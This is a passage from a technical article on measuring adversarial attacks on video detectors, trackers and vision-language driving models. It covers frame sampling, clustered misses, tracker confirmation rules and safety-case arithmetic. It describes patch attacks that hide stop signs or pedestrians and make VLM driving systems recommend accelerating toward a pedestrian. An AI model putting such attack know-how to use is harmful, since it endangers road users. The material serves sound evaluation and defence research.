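cycles between samples. Only the fractional part matters, because whole cycles bring the light back to where it was. If f × Δ is a whole number, every sample catches the same phase. That also happens if the tester takes every fifteenth frame of a video at 30 frames a second, since the samples are then half a second apart and the light completes one full cycle between them. With every tenth frame, the light advances by two-thirds of a cycle, and the samples fall at just three points in the cycle. Either one or two of these points lie in the half when the light is on, so the measured loss is about 33 or 67 per cent.

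Real lamps do not flash with perfect regularity, but that helps only a little. If the light flashes 2.01 times a second and the tester samples once a second, each sample falls just a hundredth of a cycle later than the one before, so a ten-second test covers only a tenth of the cycle.

If sampling starts at a random moment, the result is correct on average over many tests, but a single test can still give 0 or 100 per cent. Random gaps between samples are better because the samples then fall at different points in the cycle. Using every frame that the vehicle would use is best. If the vehicle itself skips frames at regular intervals, its frames can also fall at the same point in every cycle, and results of 0 or 100 per cent can occur on the road. In that case, the tester should repeat the test with several different starting frames.

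Sampling can give the right percentage of missed frames but the wrong rhythm. The emergency lights in Feldman and colleagues' study flashed about 1.3 times a second. If a tester had sampled them once a second for ten seconds, the samples would have fallen at ten evenly spaced points in the cycle, so the share of missed frames would have been about right. But the dips would have seemed to recur every 3.3 seconds instead of every 0.77. To recover the rhythm of a regular signal, a tester needs more than two samples per cycle, or more than 2.6 a second here. In a video at 30 frames a second, sampling every tenth frame is just enough, but sampling every fifteenth is not. Eykholt and colleagues saw no significant difference between those two rates in their stop-sign videos, where the stickers did not flash.

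### The chance of catching a short event

A single short event calls for a different calculation. Suppose the samples are Δ seconds apart and an event lasts L seconds, where L is shorter than Δ. The event is equally likely to begin at any moment between two samples. It will include the next sample only if it begins in the last L seconds before that sample, so the chance of catching it is

L / Δ.

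If a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a 120-second video, the gap between frames is 120 / 16 = 7.5 seconds, and the chance of catching a two-second event is 2 / 7.5, or about 27 per cent. If the 16 frames include the first and last, the 15 gaps are each 8 seconds long, and the chance falls to about a quarter. To be sure of catching the event, the model must sample a frame at least every two seconds, or about 60 frames in total. With 16 frames from an hour of video, the gap is 225 seconds and the chance is less than 1 per cent.

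The formula also applies to the projected signs. A tester who examines one frame a second has a 40 per cent chance of catching an image that lasts 400 milliseconds. If the tester examines every tenth frame of a video that runs at 30 frames a second, the samples are 333 milliseconds apart, so at least one will always include the image. The tester would still miss an image that lasts 125 milliseconds more than 60 per cent of the time.

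A test can give misleading results if it samples frames differently from the deployed system. If the tester samples more sparsely, they may miss an attack that would have worked. If the tester examines every frame but the deployed system samples sparsely, they may credit the system with finding harmful content that it would never have processed.

Vision-language models commonly sample video very sparsely. Many take a small, fixed number of frames regardless of the video's length, so longer videos have larger gaps between frames. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, tested whether five openly available models would mention violent, criminal or pornographic content in their summaries. The models usually left it out, even though people could see it clearly.

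Cao and colleagues identified sparse sampling as one of several causes of omissions. The models also compress each frame, which removes small details, and make weak use of visual information when they write the text. Omissions remained common even when the harmful content was in every frame, so more frequent sampling would not be enough by itself. When the researchers tested one model's image-processing component alone on the same videos, it identified harmful videos much more often than the complete model did. A moderation company that tested only that component would therefore overestimate how much harmful content the complete model reports, even with the right frames.

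### Attacks added separately to each frame

Software that adds an attack to a recording can produce a series of images that no real object could. As the camera moves, a printed patch changes in apparent size, angle and lighting together with the surface behind it. A digital overlay has to imitate these changes in every frame, and even small errors may change the detector's output.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared overlays with real patches. They photographed seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, from many angles and built a 3D model of each scene from the photographs. For each object, they used a single view to compute a patch designed to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. They then printed the patch, attached it to the object and photographed it again, with about 305 images per scene on average.

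For each photograph of the real patch, they estimated the camera's position and produced two artificial images from there. In one, software warped the flat patch to match the view and pasted it over an image of the clean scene. In the other, the patch was part of the three-dimensional model. The table gives the percentage of images in which the attack succeeded.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted overlay | Patch in 3D model |
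|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 50.02 | 58.55 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22 | 57.66 | 31.71 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 59.85 | 0.00 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71 | 44.47 | 63.74 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96 | 47.19 | 53.40 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89 | 55.60 | 61.63 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 13.89 | 42.17 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24 | 8.33 | 34.79 |
| All images | All angles | 45.26 | 51.72 | 45.96 |

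The overlay's predictions were furthest off close up and at a steep angle, where it predicted success in 59.85 per cent of images and the printed patch succeeded in 0.19 per cent. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the overlay showing the patch too much as it looks from the front, when a real patch would look heavily foreshortened. That cannot be the whole explanation, because at one to three metres the printed patch worked better at steep angles than from the front. With only seven objects, their particular shapes and backgrounds may matter as much as the angle.

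Overlays can also underestimate an attack, as this one did for the printed patch at every distance when viewed from the front. Its overall error was only about six percentage points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The three-dimensional model was off by less than one point overall, but beyond three metres it overestimated the attack by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the model or the camera position matter more when the object occupies few pixels, and they rely mainly on the nearer distances in the rest of their study. That is a serious limitation when testing a car that has to detect a stop sign from 40 metres away.

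Overlays can also be inconsistent from one frame to the next. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method for testing patches in driving simulators. The simulator draws a plain coloured rectangle where the patch should go, then separate software finds the rectangle's corners in each frame and pastes the patch over it. An error of a couple of pixels in locating the corners can make the patch look very different from frame to frame. Phute and colleagues argue that this inconsistency makes attacks seem stronger, and defences weaker, than they are.

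Phute and colleagues' system, ALLUDE, makes a pattern part of an object's surface before the simulator draws the scene, so the pattern stays the same as the camera moves. They optimised a pattern for a simulated Audi and ran the detector DETR on the images. With a fixed, raised camera, DETR's mean average precision for the car fell to 0.00 in all nine weather conditions. The attack was much weaker with moving cameras. Mean average precision was 0.78 when the camera flew over the car, 0.76 when it circled close by and 0.95 when it circled at a distance.

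Some of the remaining effect had little to do with the optimised pattern. Precision for the unaltered car was already down to 0.89 in the flyover and 0.94 in the close circle. A random pattern reduced it to 0.64 and 0.70, slightly lower than the optimised pattern did on both camera paths. Without the random pattern as a control, a tester might have credited the optimisation with an effect that almost any busy pattern would have had. These experiments do not isolate the error caused by pasting, because Phute and colleagues did not compare the same pattern with and without the pixel errors.

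Altering frames independently can also make an attack seem weaker. Suppose a sticker makes a detector miss a sign at half of all viewing angles. If software chooses a new angle at random for each frame, the detector has a one in 1,024 chance of missing the sign in ten given frames in a row. When a real camera approaches the sign, the angle changes slowly, so a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Ten misses in a row may then be quite likely, and a tracker is much more likely to lose the sign.

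Altering each frame independently also leaves traces that a defender can use. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that predicts the current frame by estimating how each part of the picture has moved since an earlier frame and shifting the earlier pixels to match. It then runs the same model on the real frame and the prediction. In clean video, the two outputs largely agree. If an attacker computed the alteration for the current frame alone, the prediction does not reproduce it properly, and the outputs differ.

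Xiao and colleagues scored the method by the chance that it would rate a random altered frame as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The method scored 97 to 100 per cent against independently altered frames in tests on object detection, human pose estimation and the labelling of every pixel in a scene. Stronger alterations were harder to detect. In the object-detection test, the score fell from 98.3 to 83.5 per cent when the researchers raised the limit on the change to each pixel from 2 to 32 steps on a scale of 255. With five earlier frames instead of one, the method still scored about 95 per cent at the higher limit.

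A printed sticker would probably be much harder to detect this way. It moves with the sign, so a prediction made from an earlier frame shows the sticker in the right place, and the detector is likely to make the same mistake on both images. So the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the method would protect a car from a real sticker.

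## What an average over frames hides

Even when a tester uses the right frames and a real sticker, the percentage of missed frames doesn't show where in the sequence the misses fall. A driving system can respond in opposite ways to two recordings with the same percentage.

### The same 90 per cent in four orders

Suppose an attack makes a detector miss a stop sign in 81 of 90 frames, a per-frame success rate of 90 per cent. The table shows four of the ways the nine detections could be arranged among the frames.

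| Frames with a detection | Longest run of misses | Longest run of detections | First detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth frame | 9 | 1 | Frame 10 |
| Frames 1–9 | 81 | 9 | Frame 1 |
| Frames 41–49 | 41 | 9 | Frame 41 |
| Frames 82–90 | 81 | 9 | Frame 82 |

Now suppose the system accepts a sign after six detections in a row and drops it after 60 misses in a row. In the approach at 30 miles an hour described earlier, the car could still stop during about the first 67 of 92 frames. If the detector finds the sign in every tenth frame, the system never accepts it, and the attack succeeds completely. With detections in frames 41–49, the system accepts the sign at frame 46, early enough to stop, and keeps it to the end. With detections in frames 82–90, it accepts the sign at frame 87, which is too late. With detections in frames 1–9, it accepts the sign at frame 6 but drops it at frame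 69, about when the car would have to start braking.

How likely are such long runs? If each frame is an independent trial with a 90 per cent chance of a miss, a run of at least 60 misses can start at frame 1, or at any of the next 30 frames if the frame before it was a detection. The probability is therefore

0.9^60 × (1 + 30 × 0.1) ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7 per cent. The same reasoning gives a run of six detections a probability of about 0.1^6 × (1 + 84 × 0.9), or 0.008 per cent. But if the nine detections form one block at the end, both runs are certain.

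Clustering can therefore help or hurt a hiding attack, depending on what the system requires. An attacker who wants to stop the system from accepting a sign can tolerate scattered detections, but fails if six occur in a row. Scattered detections are a problem for an attacker who wants the system to drop a sign it has already accepted, because each one restarts the count of misses.

A tester can check whether misses are clustered by shuffling the recorded outcomes many times and comparing the longest run of misses in each shuffle with the longest in the original order. If 81 misses and nine detections fall in random order, only about one order in 5,000 contains a run of 60 misses, so a tester who sees one can be fairly sure that the misses are clustered.

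### Real misses come in clusters

A detector that fails in one frame is more likely to fail in the next, because the cause usually lasts for more than one frame. Alve and Siddique (2024), in *Smart Surveillance*, ran several trackers on two short street videos with 1,515 labelled appearances of people. One widely used tracker found 93.9 per cent of the people in clear view, but only 39.9 per cent of those whom another person covered by at least 30 per cent. By these figures, the 39 per cent of appearances with an overlap accounted for about 86 per cent of the misses. Alve and Siddique attribute this to the detector, which seldom finds a partly hidden person. An overlap between two pedestrians lasts for many frames, so the detector's misses also continue over many frames.

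They also simulated an unreliable detector by deleting each detection with a probability of 30 per cent. A tracker that kept reporting each person for up to three frames without a detection lost only 1.4 points from its accuracy score of 67.1. But they acknowledge that their deletions were random, "whereas real misses cluster during occlusion". With independent deletions, the chance of losing four given detections in a row is 0.3^4, or 0.8 per cent, so the three-frame allowance covers nearly every gap. If the same 30 per cent went missing in blocks of ten consecutive frames, the tracker would stop reporting the person during every block. The simulation therefore probably makes the tracker look more robust than it is.

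Wang and colleagues also used random deletions in their simulation of a car driving towards altered signs. The error there could be in either direction, because random deletion breaks up runs of detections as well as runs of misses.

Detectors also flicker when nothing visible has changed. In 2019, two groups measured this on ordinary, unattacked video. The models they used are now old, but both studies are useful for deciding what a clean recording should look like.

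Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, built 3,139 sets of similar frames from two video collections. For each set, they picked one frame at random from a video and added up to ten neighbouring frames on either side, covering about a third of a second each way. Four people compared every neighbour with the chosen frame and discarded about a fifth of the pairs because the two frames looked different or had the wrong label. After this, the sets typically contained 20 neighbours.

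The team scored each model on the chosen frames alone and on the worst frame in each set. The median accuracy of 45 classifiers was 16 points lower on the worst frames in one collection and 10 points lower in the other. For three detectors, the median drop in mean average precision was 14 points. The detectors misplaced boxes as well as mislabeling objects, since the score still fell by 11 to 12 points when the researchers ignored the labels and scored only the position of the boxes.

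These drops are measured on the worst of about 20 frames, a harsh standard on which any model that errs occasionally will do badly. A comparison with independent errors is more informative. A standard classifier classified 67.5 per cent of the chosen frames correctly and got every frame right in 52.5 per cent of the sets. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 21 frames right in about one set in 4,000. The model was therefore consistently right or consistently wrong on most videos. Further training on video frames raised its accuracy by 13 points on the first collection but left the gap between chosen and worst frames at 15 points.

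Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, looked for the causes of very short failures. They ran the detectors SSD and M2Det on 73 videos and searched for single frames in which an object's score dropped although it was at least 0.5 in the frames before and after. They found such drops in a few per cent of about 8,000 frames. Some would not count as misses in an ordinary test, since a drop from 0.65 to 0.55 met their definition but the object would still be detected at a threshold of 0.5.

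About 60 to 70 per cent of the dips had a visible cause, such as motion blur, a cluttered background or something passing in front of the object. Another 20 to 30 per cent came from the design of the detectors. Both detectors start from a grid of template boxes with fixed sizes and positions, called anchor boxes, and adjust the ones that fit best. When an object grows or moves, a different template becomes the best fit, and near the changeover both templates may give it a low score. Hosoya and colleagues confirmed this by enlarging and shrinking a problem frame in steps of 2 per cent. In a typical case, the score was lowest near the original size and recovered as the frame grew or shrank.

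A sign grows steadily in the picture as a car approaches, so it passes through these changeovers at particular distances. A detector may therefore miss the same sign at the same distance on drive after drive. Without a clean drive for comparison, a tester could easily mistake these repeated misses for the effect of a sticker. Mean average precision does little to reveal them because, as Hosoya and colleagues point out, momentary misses are too rare to change it much.

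### How many trials are 90 frames?

Clustering also makes the percentage less certain than it would be with the same number of independent frames. The correlation ρ between the outcomes of neighbouring frames, each a detection or a miss, equals the chance of a miss after a miss minus the chance of a miss after a detection. It is 0 for independent frames and 1 if the outcome never changes.

If the correlation fades by the same factor with each further frame, which statisticians call first-order correlation, then n frames give about as much information about the miss rate as

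n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent frames. This number is the effective sample size. For 90 frames and a correlation of 0.9, it is 90 × 0.1 / 1.9, or about 4.7. The standard error, which indicates how far a measured rate typically lies from the true one, rises accordingly. For a miss rate of 90 per cent, it is 3.2 percentage points with 90 independent frames and nearly 14 with 4.7.

A correlation of 0.9 isn't extreme. With a miss rate of 90 per cent, another miss follows a miss 99 per cent of the time, and another detection follows a detection 91 per cent of the time. Runs of detections then last about 11 frames on average, or roughly a third of a second of ordinary video. With this correlation, the chance of 60 misses in a row within 90 frames rises from 0.7 per cent to about 65 per cent, and the chance of six detections in a row rises from 0.008 per cent to a little over 40 per cent.

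Filming at a higher frame rate does not increase the effective sample size. If the camera records twice as many frames in the same three seconds, neighbouring frames become more alike, the correlation rises to about 0.95, and the effective sample size is still 4.7. It also stays at 4.7 if the tester keeps only every third frame, although the tester then loses detail about the lengths of the runs. Eykholt and colleagues covered a stop sign with an altered poster in an outdoor test that had 215 frames. If the correlation there was also 0.9, those frames were equivalent to about 11 independent ones.

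The formula assumes a constant chance of a miss, which is rarely true as a car approaches a sign, because the sign gets larger in the frame. A tester cannot tell from a single drive whether a detector's errors tend to persist or whether it detects large signs more reliably. All frames from one drive also share the same light, camera and sticker, including any crease in the sticker, so adding more frames from that drive can't average out their effects.

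The drive or the clip should be the unit of repetition. The tester works out one result for each drive, such as the miss rate or the distance at which the detector first found the sign, and then compares drives. Suppose ten drives of equal length give a pooled miss rate of 90 per cent. The detector may have missed 90 per cent of the frames in every drive, or all of them in nine drives and none in the tenth. These are very different findings about the attack, but the pooled rate is the same for both.

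Counting drives rather than frames also supports only weaker conclusions. If a sticker hides a sign completely in all ten drives, the 95 per cent upper limit on the sticker's failure rate is still 26 per cent of drives. A tester who treated 900 frames from those drives as independent trials would put the limit at 0.3 per cent.

Some researchers already take this into account. Alve and Siddique calculated margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole clips instead of single frames. Their main benchmark had 5,800 frames but only seven clips, so the margins were wide.

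### The delay before the first detection

A sequence of outcomes also shows when the detector first found the object. Metrics that treat each frame as a separate picture are insensitive to this timing. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) demonstrated this in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* by altering a detector's output. When they suppressed the first five detections of every object, mean average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while their measure of delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. When they instead raised the scores of detections that came more than 20 frames after an object had appeared, mean average precision rose to 0.70 and the delay stayed almost the same.

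The basic measure is simple: count the frames between an object's appearance and its first detection. But a detector that reported objects everywhere would have no delay at all, so Mao and colleagues fixed the rate of false alarms. They measured the delay at six rates, from 0.1 to 3.2 false alarms per labelled object, and counted every delay above 30 frames as 30. They then converted the mean delay D at each rate into a probability,

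p = 1 / (D + 1),

which is the chance of detection per frame that would produce this delay if frames were independent. Finally, they averaged the six probabilities and converted the result back into frames. This gives short delays more weight, because waiting one frame instead of none makes a bigger practical difference than waiting 15 instead of 14.

Mao and colleagues applied the measure to detectors designed for video. One detector, which used temporal fusion to combine information from several frames inside the network, had a higher mean average precision than a single-frame detector of the same family (0.675 versus 0.642) but a longer delay (10.2 frames versus 9.0). In an example they plotted, its confidence in a new object rose slowly, while the single-frame detector's confidence fluctuated and crossed the threshold earlier.

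The difference of 1.2 frames is small. At 30 frames a second it is 0.04 seconds, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels about half a metre in that time. But the cap of 30 frames hides the longest delays, which are the most dangerous. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the single-frame detector took more than 100 frames to find 10.2 per cent of the objects. If its results had been independent from frame to frame, only 5.3 per cent would have taken that long. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 3.6 and 0.4 per cent. The slowest cases that Mao and colleagues examined were small, blurred or partly hidden objects, which stay hard to detect for a long time.

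Alve and Siddique saw a similar pattern with a newer detector, YOLO11n, in a surveillance camera that records only when it detects a person or vehicle. When they ran the detector on every 16th frame instead of every frame, the camera still stored over 99 per cent of event frames, but the median time from the start of an event to the first detection rose from 0.40 to 1.03 seconds. The camera buffers the previous second of video and adds it to the recording, so little footage is usually lost. A buffer can't make up for a late detection in a car, which travels about 13 metres in a second at 30 miles an hour. The benchmark contained only 27 events, so the exact delays are less reliable than the pattern.

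If the detector never finds an object during a drive, that drive has no first detection to measure. Leaving such drives out would make the average delay look shorter, and an attack that hid a sign completely might appear to cause no delay. The tester should count these drives separately.

### The longest run of misses

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, measured the longest unbroken stretch of frames in which a detector missed a pedestrian. Under the usual rule, a box that covers only a person's head and shoulders may count as a miss because it overlaps too little with the correct box. They argued that a car would still brake for a pedestrian it had only partly detected, so they counted a miss only when no box touched the person.

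The road test used an A4 print of a patch, attached to the chest of a person standing still and filmed with a phone from a car approaching at about 7 kilometres an hour. It compared the paper's own patch, P³A, with three earlier ones. The table lists the results beside the methods' scores on digital images against the detector YOLO v4-tiny.

| Patch | Images with a completely undetected person | Longest run of misses on the road |
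|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 26.2% | 12 frames (0.40 s) |
| NAP | 30.6% | 5 frames (0.17 s) |
| T-SEA | 44.1% | 9 frames (0.30 s) |
| P³A | 50.5% | 69 frames (2.30 s) |

The digital scores of T-SEA and P³A are six points apart, but P³A's longest run is more than seven times T-SEA's. AdvPatch has the lowest digital score, barely above the 23.1 per cent for a random pattern, but it has the second-longest run. The comparison is rough, because digital images and a printed patch differ in more than frame order. Cao and colleagues also describe the road test as simple and report no repeat drives. The differences between runs of 5, 9 and 12 frames could easily be chance, though the run of 69 is harder to explain that way.

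The number of frames in a run also depends on the car's speed. The long run for P³A lasted 69 frames and covered roughly the last four metres before the car, moving at 7 kilometres an hour, reached the person. A car at 30 miles an hour covers four metres in 0.3 seconds, so if the patch works only at close range, the same failure would last only nine frames. It is therefore better to report runs in metres as well as frames, and to say where they begin. A car at 7 kilometres an hour can stop in well under four metres, so it could still have avoided the pedestrian if it had detected them just before the run began.

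The longest run of misses is also an imperfect measure, because a single stray detection can cut it in half. If a detector finds a sign only in the 41st of 81 frames, the longest run is 40 frames. Some systems would ignore that one detection, so they would effectively miss the sign in all 81.

### Runs in vision-language driving models

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues reported both the per-frame success rate and the longest run of successful frames. They tested three systems that take camera images and recommend driving actions in words. In a simulator, they put altered advertisements on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a motorway. They counted a frame as a success if the system recommended the unsafe action the attacker wanted, such as accelerating towards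 the pedestrian.

The attacks succeeded in 73.5 to 76.0 per cent of frames, depending on the system. Without the patches, the systems gave inappropriate recommendations in 3.8 to 6.3 per cent of frames. The difference remained clear when Fernandez and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for correlation between frames from the same trial. The longest run of successes averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, depending on the system and the scene.

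The high success rate accounts for most of the length of the reported runs. Each trial used 8 to 12 frames. If each of ten frames has an independent 75 per cent chance of success, the longest run of successes averages about five frames. The reported runs of 6 to 8 frames are somewhat longer, which suggests clustering, but much less than their length alone might imply.

Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring agreement among three to five frames would not stop the attacks, but they did not test one. Their frames were half a second apart, so five of them span two seconds. A filter that checks five neighbouring frames of ordinary video covers less than a fifth of a second, and they did not test the frames between their samples.

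The motorway figures are also hard to reconcile with the set-up. The billboard became visible at about 80 metres, which a car at 85 kilometres an hour covers in 3.4 seconds. Sampling every half second would give only seven frames in that time, fewer than the average run of 7.8 reported for one system. The car may have slowed down, or the sampling may have differed from the description. Either way, a run length is difficult to interpret without the times and distances of the frames.

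### Onset and coverage

A tester may also want to know how soon an attack takes effect and how much of the video it then spoils. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) defined measures for both in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*. They studied models that outline a chosen object throughout a video. The user marks the object at the start, for example with a box, and the model follows it using a memory of earlier frames. The attack adds the same faint pattern to every frame.

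Shen and colleagues first excluded frames in which the model did badly even without the attack. Among the remaining frames, they counted a failure wherever the attack cut the model's score by at least half. They then calculated three quantities:

- Onset, which they call latency, is the position of the first failed frame as a percentage of the valid frames.
- Coverage is the percentage of valid frames that failed.
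- Delayed coverage is the coverage from frame k onwards when the attack starts only at frame k.

On one set of videos, with the object's exact outline given at the start, an earlier attack on the model SAM3 had an average onset of 52.5 per cent and a coverage of 35.9 per cent. The team's attack had an average onset of 5.5 per cent and a coverage of 89.2 per cent.

The measures were most informative when the team compared two weaker versions of its attack, one optimised only on the first frame and the other only on later frames. With the pattern on every frame, the model's average scores were similar, at 26.2 and 28.9 out of 100, and the onsets were almost identical at about 21 per cent. But when the attack began at frame 20, the version optimised on the first frame covered 68.5 per cent of the remaining valid frames, and the other covered 87.8 per cent. An attacker who can interfere only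 after the model has started following an object would therefore do much better with the version optimised on later frames, which the average scores don't show.

However, coverage by itself is still a per-frame success rate. It has a better denominator because it leaves out frames in which the model fails anyway, but shuffling the frames would not change it. In the stop-sign example, coverage is 90 per cent for all four orders, provided the detector finds the unaltered sign in every frame.

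Averaging the onset over many videos creates a similar problem. Shen and colleagues set the onset to 100 per cent when an attack never causes a failure, so an average of about 50 per cent can mean that the attack takes effect halfway through every video, or that it works immediately in half of them and never in the rest. To distinguish the two, a tester has to report how many videos had no failure and give the onset for the others.

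## How confirmation rules and trackers filter frame errors

The tracker that receives the detections determines whether a run of misses removes a stop sign from a car's list of objects. Simpler systems have no tracker, only a confirmation rule such as "six detections in the last twelve images". Both filter out brief errors, so a frame-by-frame test can make the whole system look worse than it is, or better if the detector's errors last long enough.

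### One cycle of a tracker

Numbers make the tracking procedure that Jia and colleagues described easier to follow. Suppose a tracker is following a stop sign whose box is 40 pixels square. It has stored the horizontal position of the box's centre, x = 600 pixels, and its velocity, v = 2 pixels per frame to the right. When a new frame arrives, the tracker first predicts where the sign should now be:

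predicted position = x + v = 602.

The tracker then compares this prediction with the new detections, usually by overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector reports the sign at 606, the two boxes are offset by 4 pixels and their overlap is 36/44, or 0.82. When there are several objects, the tracker pairs predictions with detections to maximize the total overlap, and rejects any pair that overlaps too little.

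Finally, the tracker corrects its position and velocity with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement:

new position = 602 + g × (606 − 602)

new velocity = 2 + h × (606 − 602).

With weights of g = 0.5 and h = 0.2, the sign is now at 604 and moving at 2.8 pixels per frame. The filter computes the weights partly from a setting for how noisy the detections are. The higher the engineer sets the noise, the nearer the track stays to the prediction and the less closely it follows each detection. A single misplaced box moves the track only part of the way toward the box, but it also changes the velocity, which affects every later prediction.

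If no detection matches, the tracker uses the prediction as the new position, so the planner still receives a stop sign that the detector has missed. But any error in the estimated velocity moves the prediction further from the sign with each miss. If the velocity is wrong by one pixel per frame, the prediction is 22 pixels off after 22 misses, and its overlap with the real sign has fallen to 0.29. A tracker that requires an overlap of 0.3 would treat the sign as a new object when the detector found it again.

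### Accepting and dropping an object

The tracker accepts an object after a set number of detections in a row, called the hit count (H), and drops it after a set number of frames without a match, called the reserved age (R). For their main settings, Jia and colleagues followed a recommendation from earlier tracking research and set H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate. At 30 frames a second, H is 6 and R is 60, so the tracker takes 0.2 seconds to accept an object and two seconds to drop it. A car at 30 miles an hour travels 2.7 metres in 0.2 seconds and 27 metres in two seconds.

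How long the tracker takes to accept or drop a sign depends on the frame rate as well as these counts. If the software passes only every fifth frame to the detector but keeps the same counts, the tracker takes one second to accept a sign and ten seconds to drop it. A tester who replays recorded detections through a tracker therefore has to match both the counts and the rate at which frames arrive.

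Because R is ten times H, a short appearing attack can have a long effect. Six false detections in a row put a non-existent object on the list, where it stays for two seconds. In a 90-frame video, the attack succeeds in only 6.7 per cent of frames, but the false object is on the list for two-thirds of the video.

A hiding attack needs 60 misses in a row to remove an object that the tracker has already accepted, but far fewer to keep a new one off the list. If a stop sign has carried a sticker since it came into view, a miss in one frame out of every six (17 per cent) is enough, provided the misses are evenly spaced. Some systems also use spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign on the list until the vehicle has passed it, regardless of later misses.

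### The 60-frame requirement of 2019

Jia and colleagues used the settings H = 6 and R = 60 to argue that the hiding attacks published by 2019 were too unreliable to affect a driving system. They reasoned that such an attack must succeed in 60 consecutive frames to be sure of removing an object. They converted this into a required success rate of more than 59/60, or 98.3 per cent, and noted that no published attack had come close to that rate.

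The conversion holds only for a video exactly 60 frames long, where a rate above 59/60 means that the attack succeeded in every frame. If 98.3 per cent is instead the chance of success in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of 60 successes in a row is

(59/60)^60 ≈ 0.36.

If misses are independent, an even chance of missing 60 frames in a row requires a per-frame miss rate of about 98.9 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance requires 99.8 per cent. In practice, misses cluster, so a much lower rate can be enough. In the 92-frame approach to a stop sign described earlier, 60 misses in a row amount to a per-frame miss rate of only 65 per cent.

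The value of R also strongly affects the requirement. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that deployed systems usually use smaller values of H and R, and they repeated their test with H = 2 and R = 5. If frames are independent, a per-frame rate of only 87 per cent gives an even chance of five successes in a row. One road test that they cited had reached 72 per cent at 30 kilometres an hour. At that rate, the chance of success in every frame of a given run is about three in a billion for 60 frames and 19 per cent for five. A few seconds of video contain many runs of five frames.

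Jia and colleagues used 20 clips of ordinary driving in which the tracker was already following the target vehicle, and hid the vehicle from the detector YOLOv3 with digital patches. They counted an attack as successful if the vehicle no longer matched its old track when the attack ended. Plain hiding succeeded well before the 60th frame in up to about 25 per cent of cases. They explain that the camera car may turn while the vehicle is hidden, so the tracker's prediction drifts away from the vehicle's real position. They also found that tracker hijacking, which attacks the tracker's correction step, needs far fewer frames than plain hiding.

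Their main point, that detection accuracy alone does not show how well an attack works against the tracker, has held up better than the 98.3 per cent figure. They urged researchers to measure the tracker's output too.

### From missed frames to a safety case

Safety engineers have the related problem of working out how often a vehicle's detector can be allowed to miss something, given how often the vehicle is allowed to crash. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues did this as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Their detector used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and produced ten frames a second, but the same reasoning applies to a camera.

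Salay and colleagues considered a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometres an hour. The car keeps braking until its tracker loses the stopped vehicle, which happens after nine missed frames in a row. They calculated from physics and simulation that, in the worst case, a 0.48-second interruption in braking causes a collision. At ten frames a second, that is about five more frames, so they set the danger threshold at 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames in a row.

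The longest approach lasted 55 frames. If each frame has the same independent chance m of a miss, the chance of at least k misses in n frames is

P = Σ C(n, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames from n. Here n is 55 and k is 14.

To estimate m, Salay and colleagues ran the detector on single frames with a vehicle ahead. It missed the vehicle in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 per cent of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, their formula used upper limits for these rates, which were 6.7 per cent for ordinary scenes and 11.0 per cent for crowded ones. The chance of at least 14 misses was then about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting these by how often each kind of scene occurs gave an overall figure of about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

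The detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in crowded scenes, but these scenes still account for almost nine-tenths of that figure because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Testing on more frames might therefore lower the estimated risk considerably without any change to the detector.

The calculation is cautious in that it treats any 14 misses in 55 frames as dangerous, even if they are scattered, although the tracker loses the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. If misses are independent and occur in 6.7 per cent of frames, the chance of nine in a row during the approach is about one in a billion.

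But Salay and colleagues admit that independence is a poor assumption for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses such a vehicle once will probably keep missing it. If just one stopped vehicle in 10,000 were invisible to the detector throughout the approach, that would add as much risk as their entire estimate. A test on ordinary vehicles could easily include no such vehicle.

### Six detections in twelve images

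*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a similar example from aviation, with a simpler confirmation rule. The system detects "No Entry" signs at airports and warns the pilot of a taxiing aircraft. A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilot should also be watching for the signs. Under the safety analysis, the detector and its confirmation rule may miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, or 1 in 5,000.

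The system has time to process 12 images of a sign, given the aircraft's taxiing speed and the pilot's reaction time. Pai modelled the images as independent trials and used the same formula as Salay and colleagues to find combinations of confirmation threshold and miss rate that meet the target. He chose a threshold of six detections, in any order, and a miss rate of at most 10 per cent per image. The highest miss rate that meets the target with that threshold is about 12.4 per cent, so 10 per cent leaves some margin.

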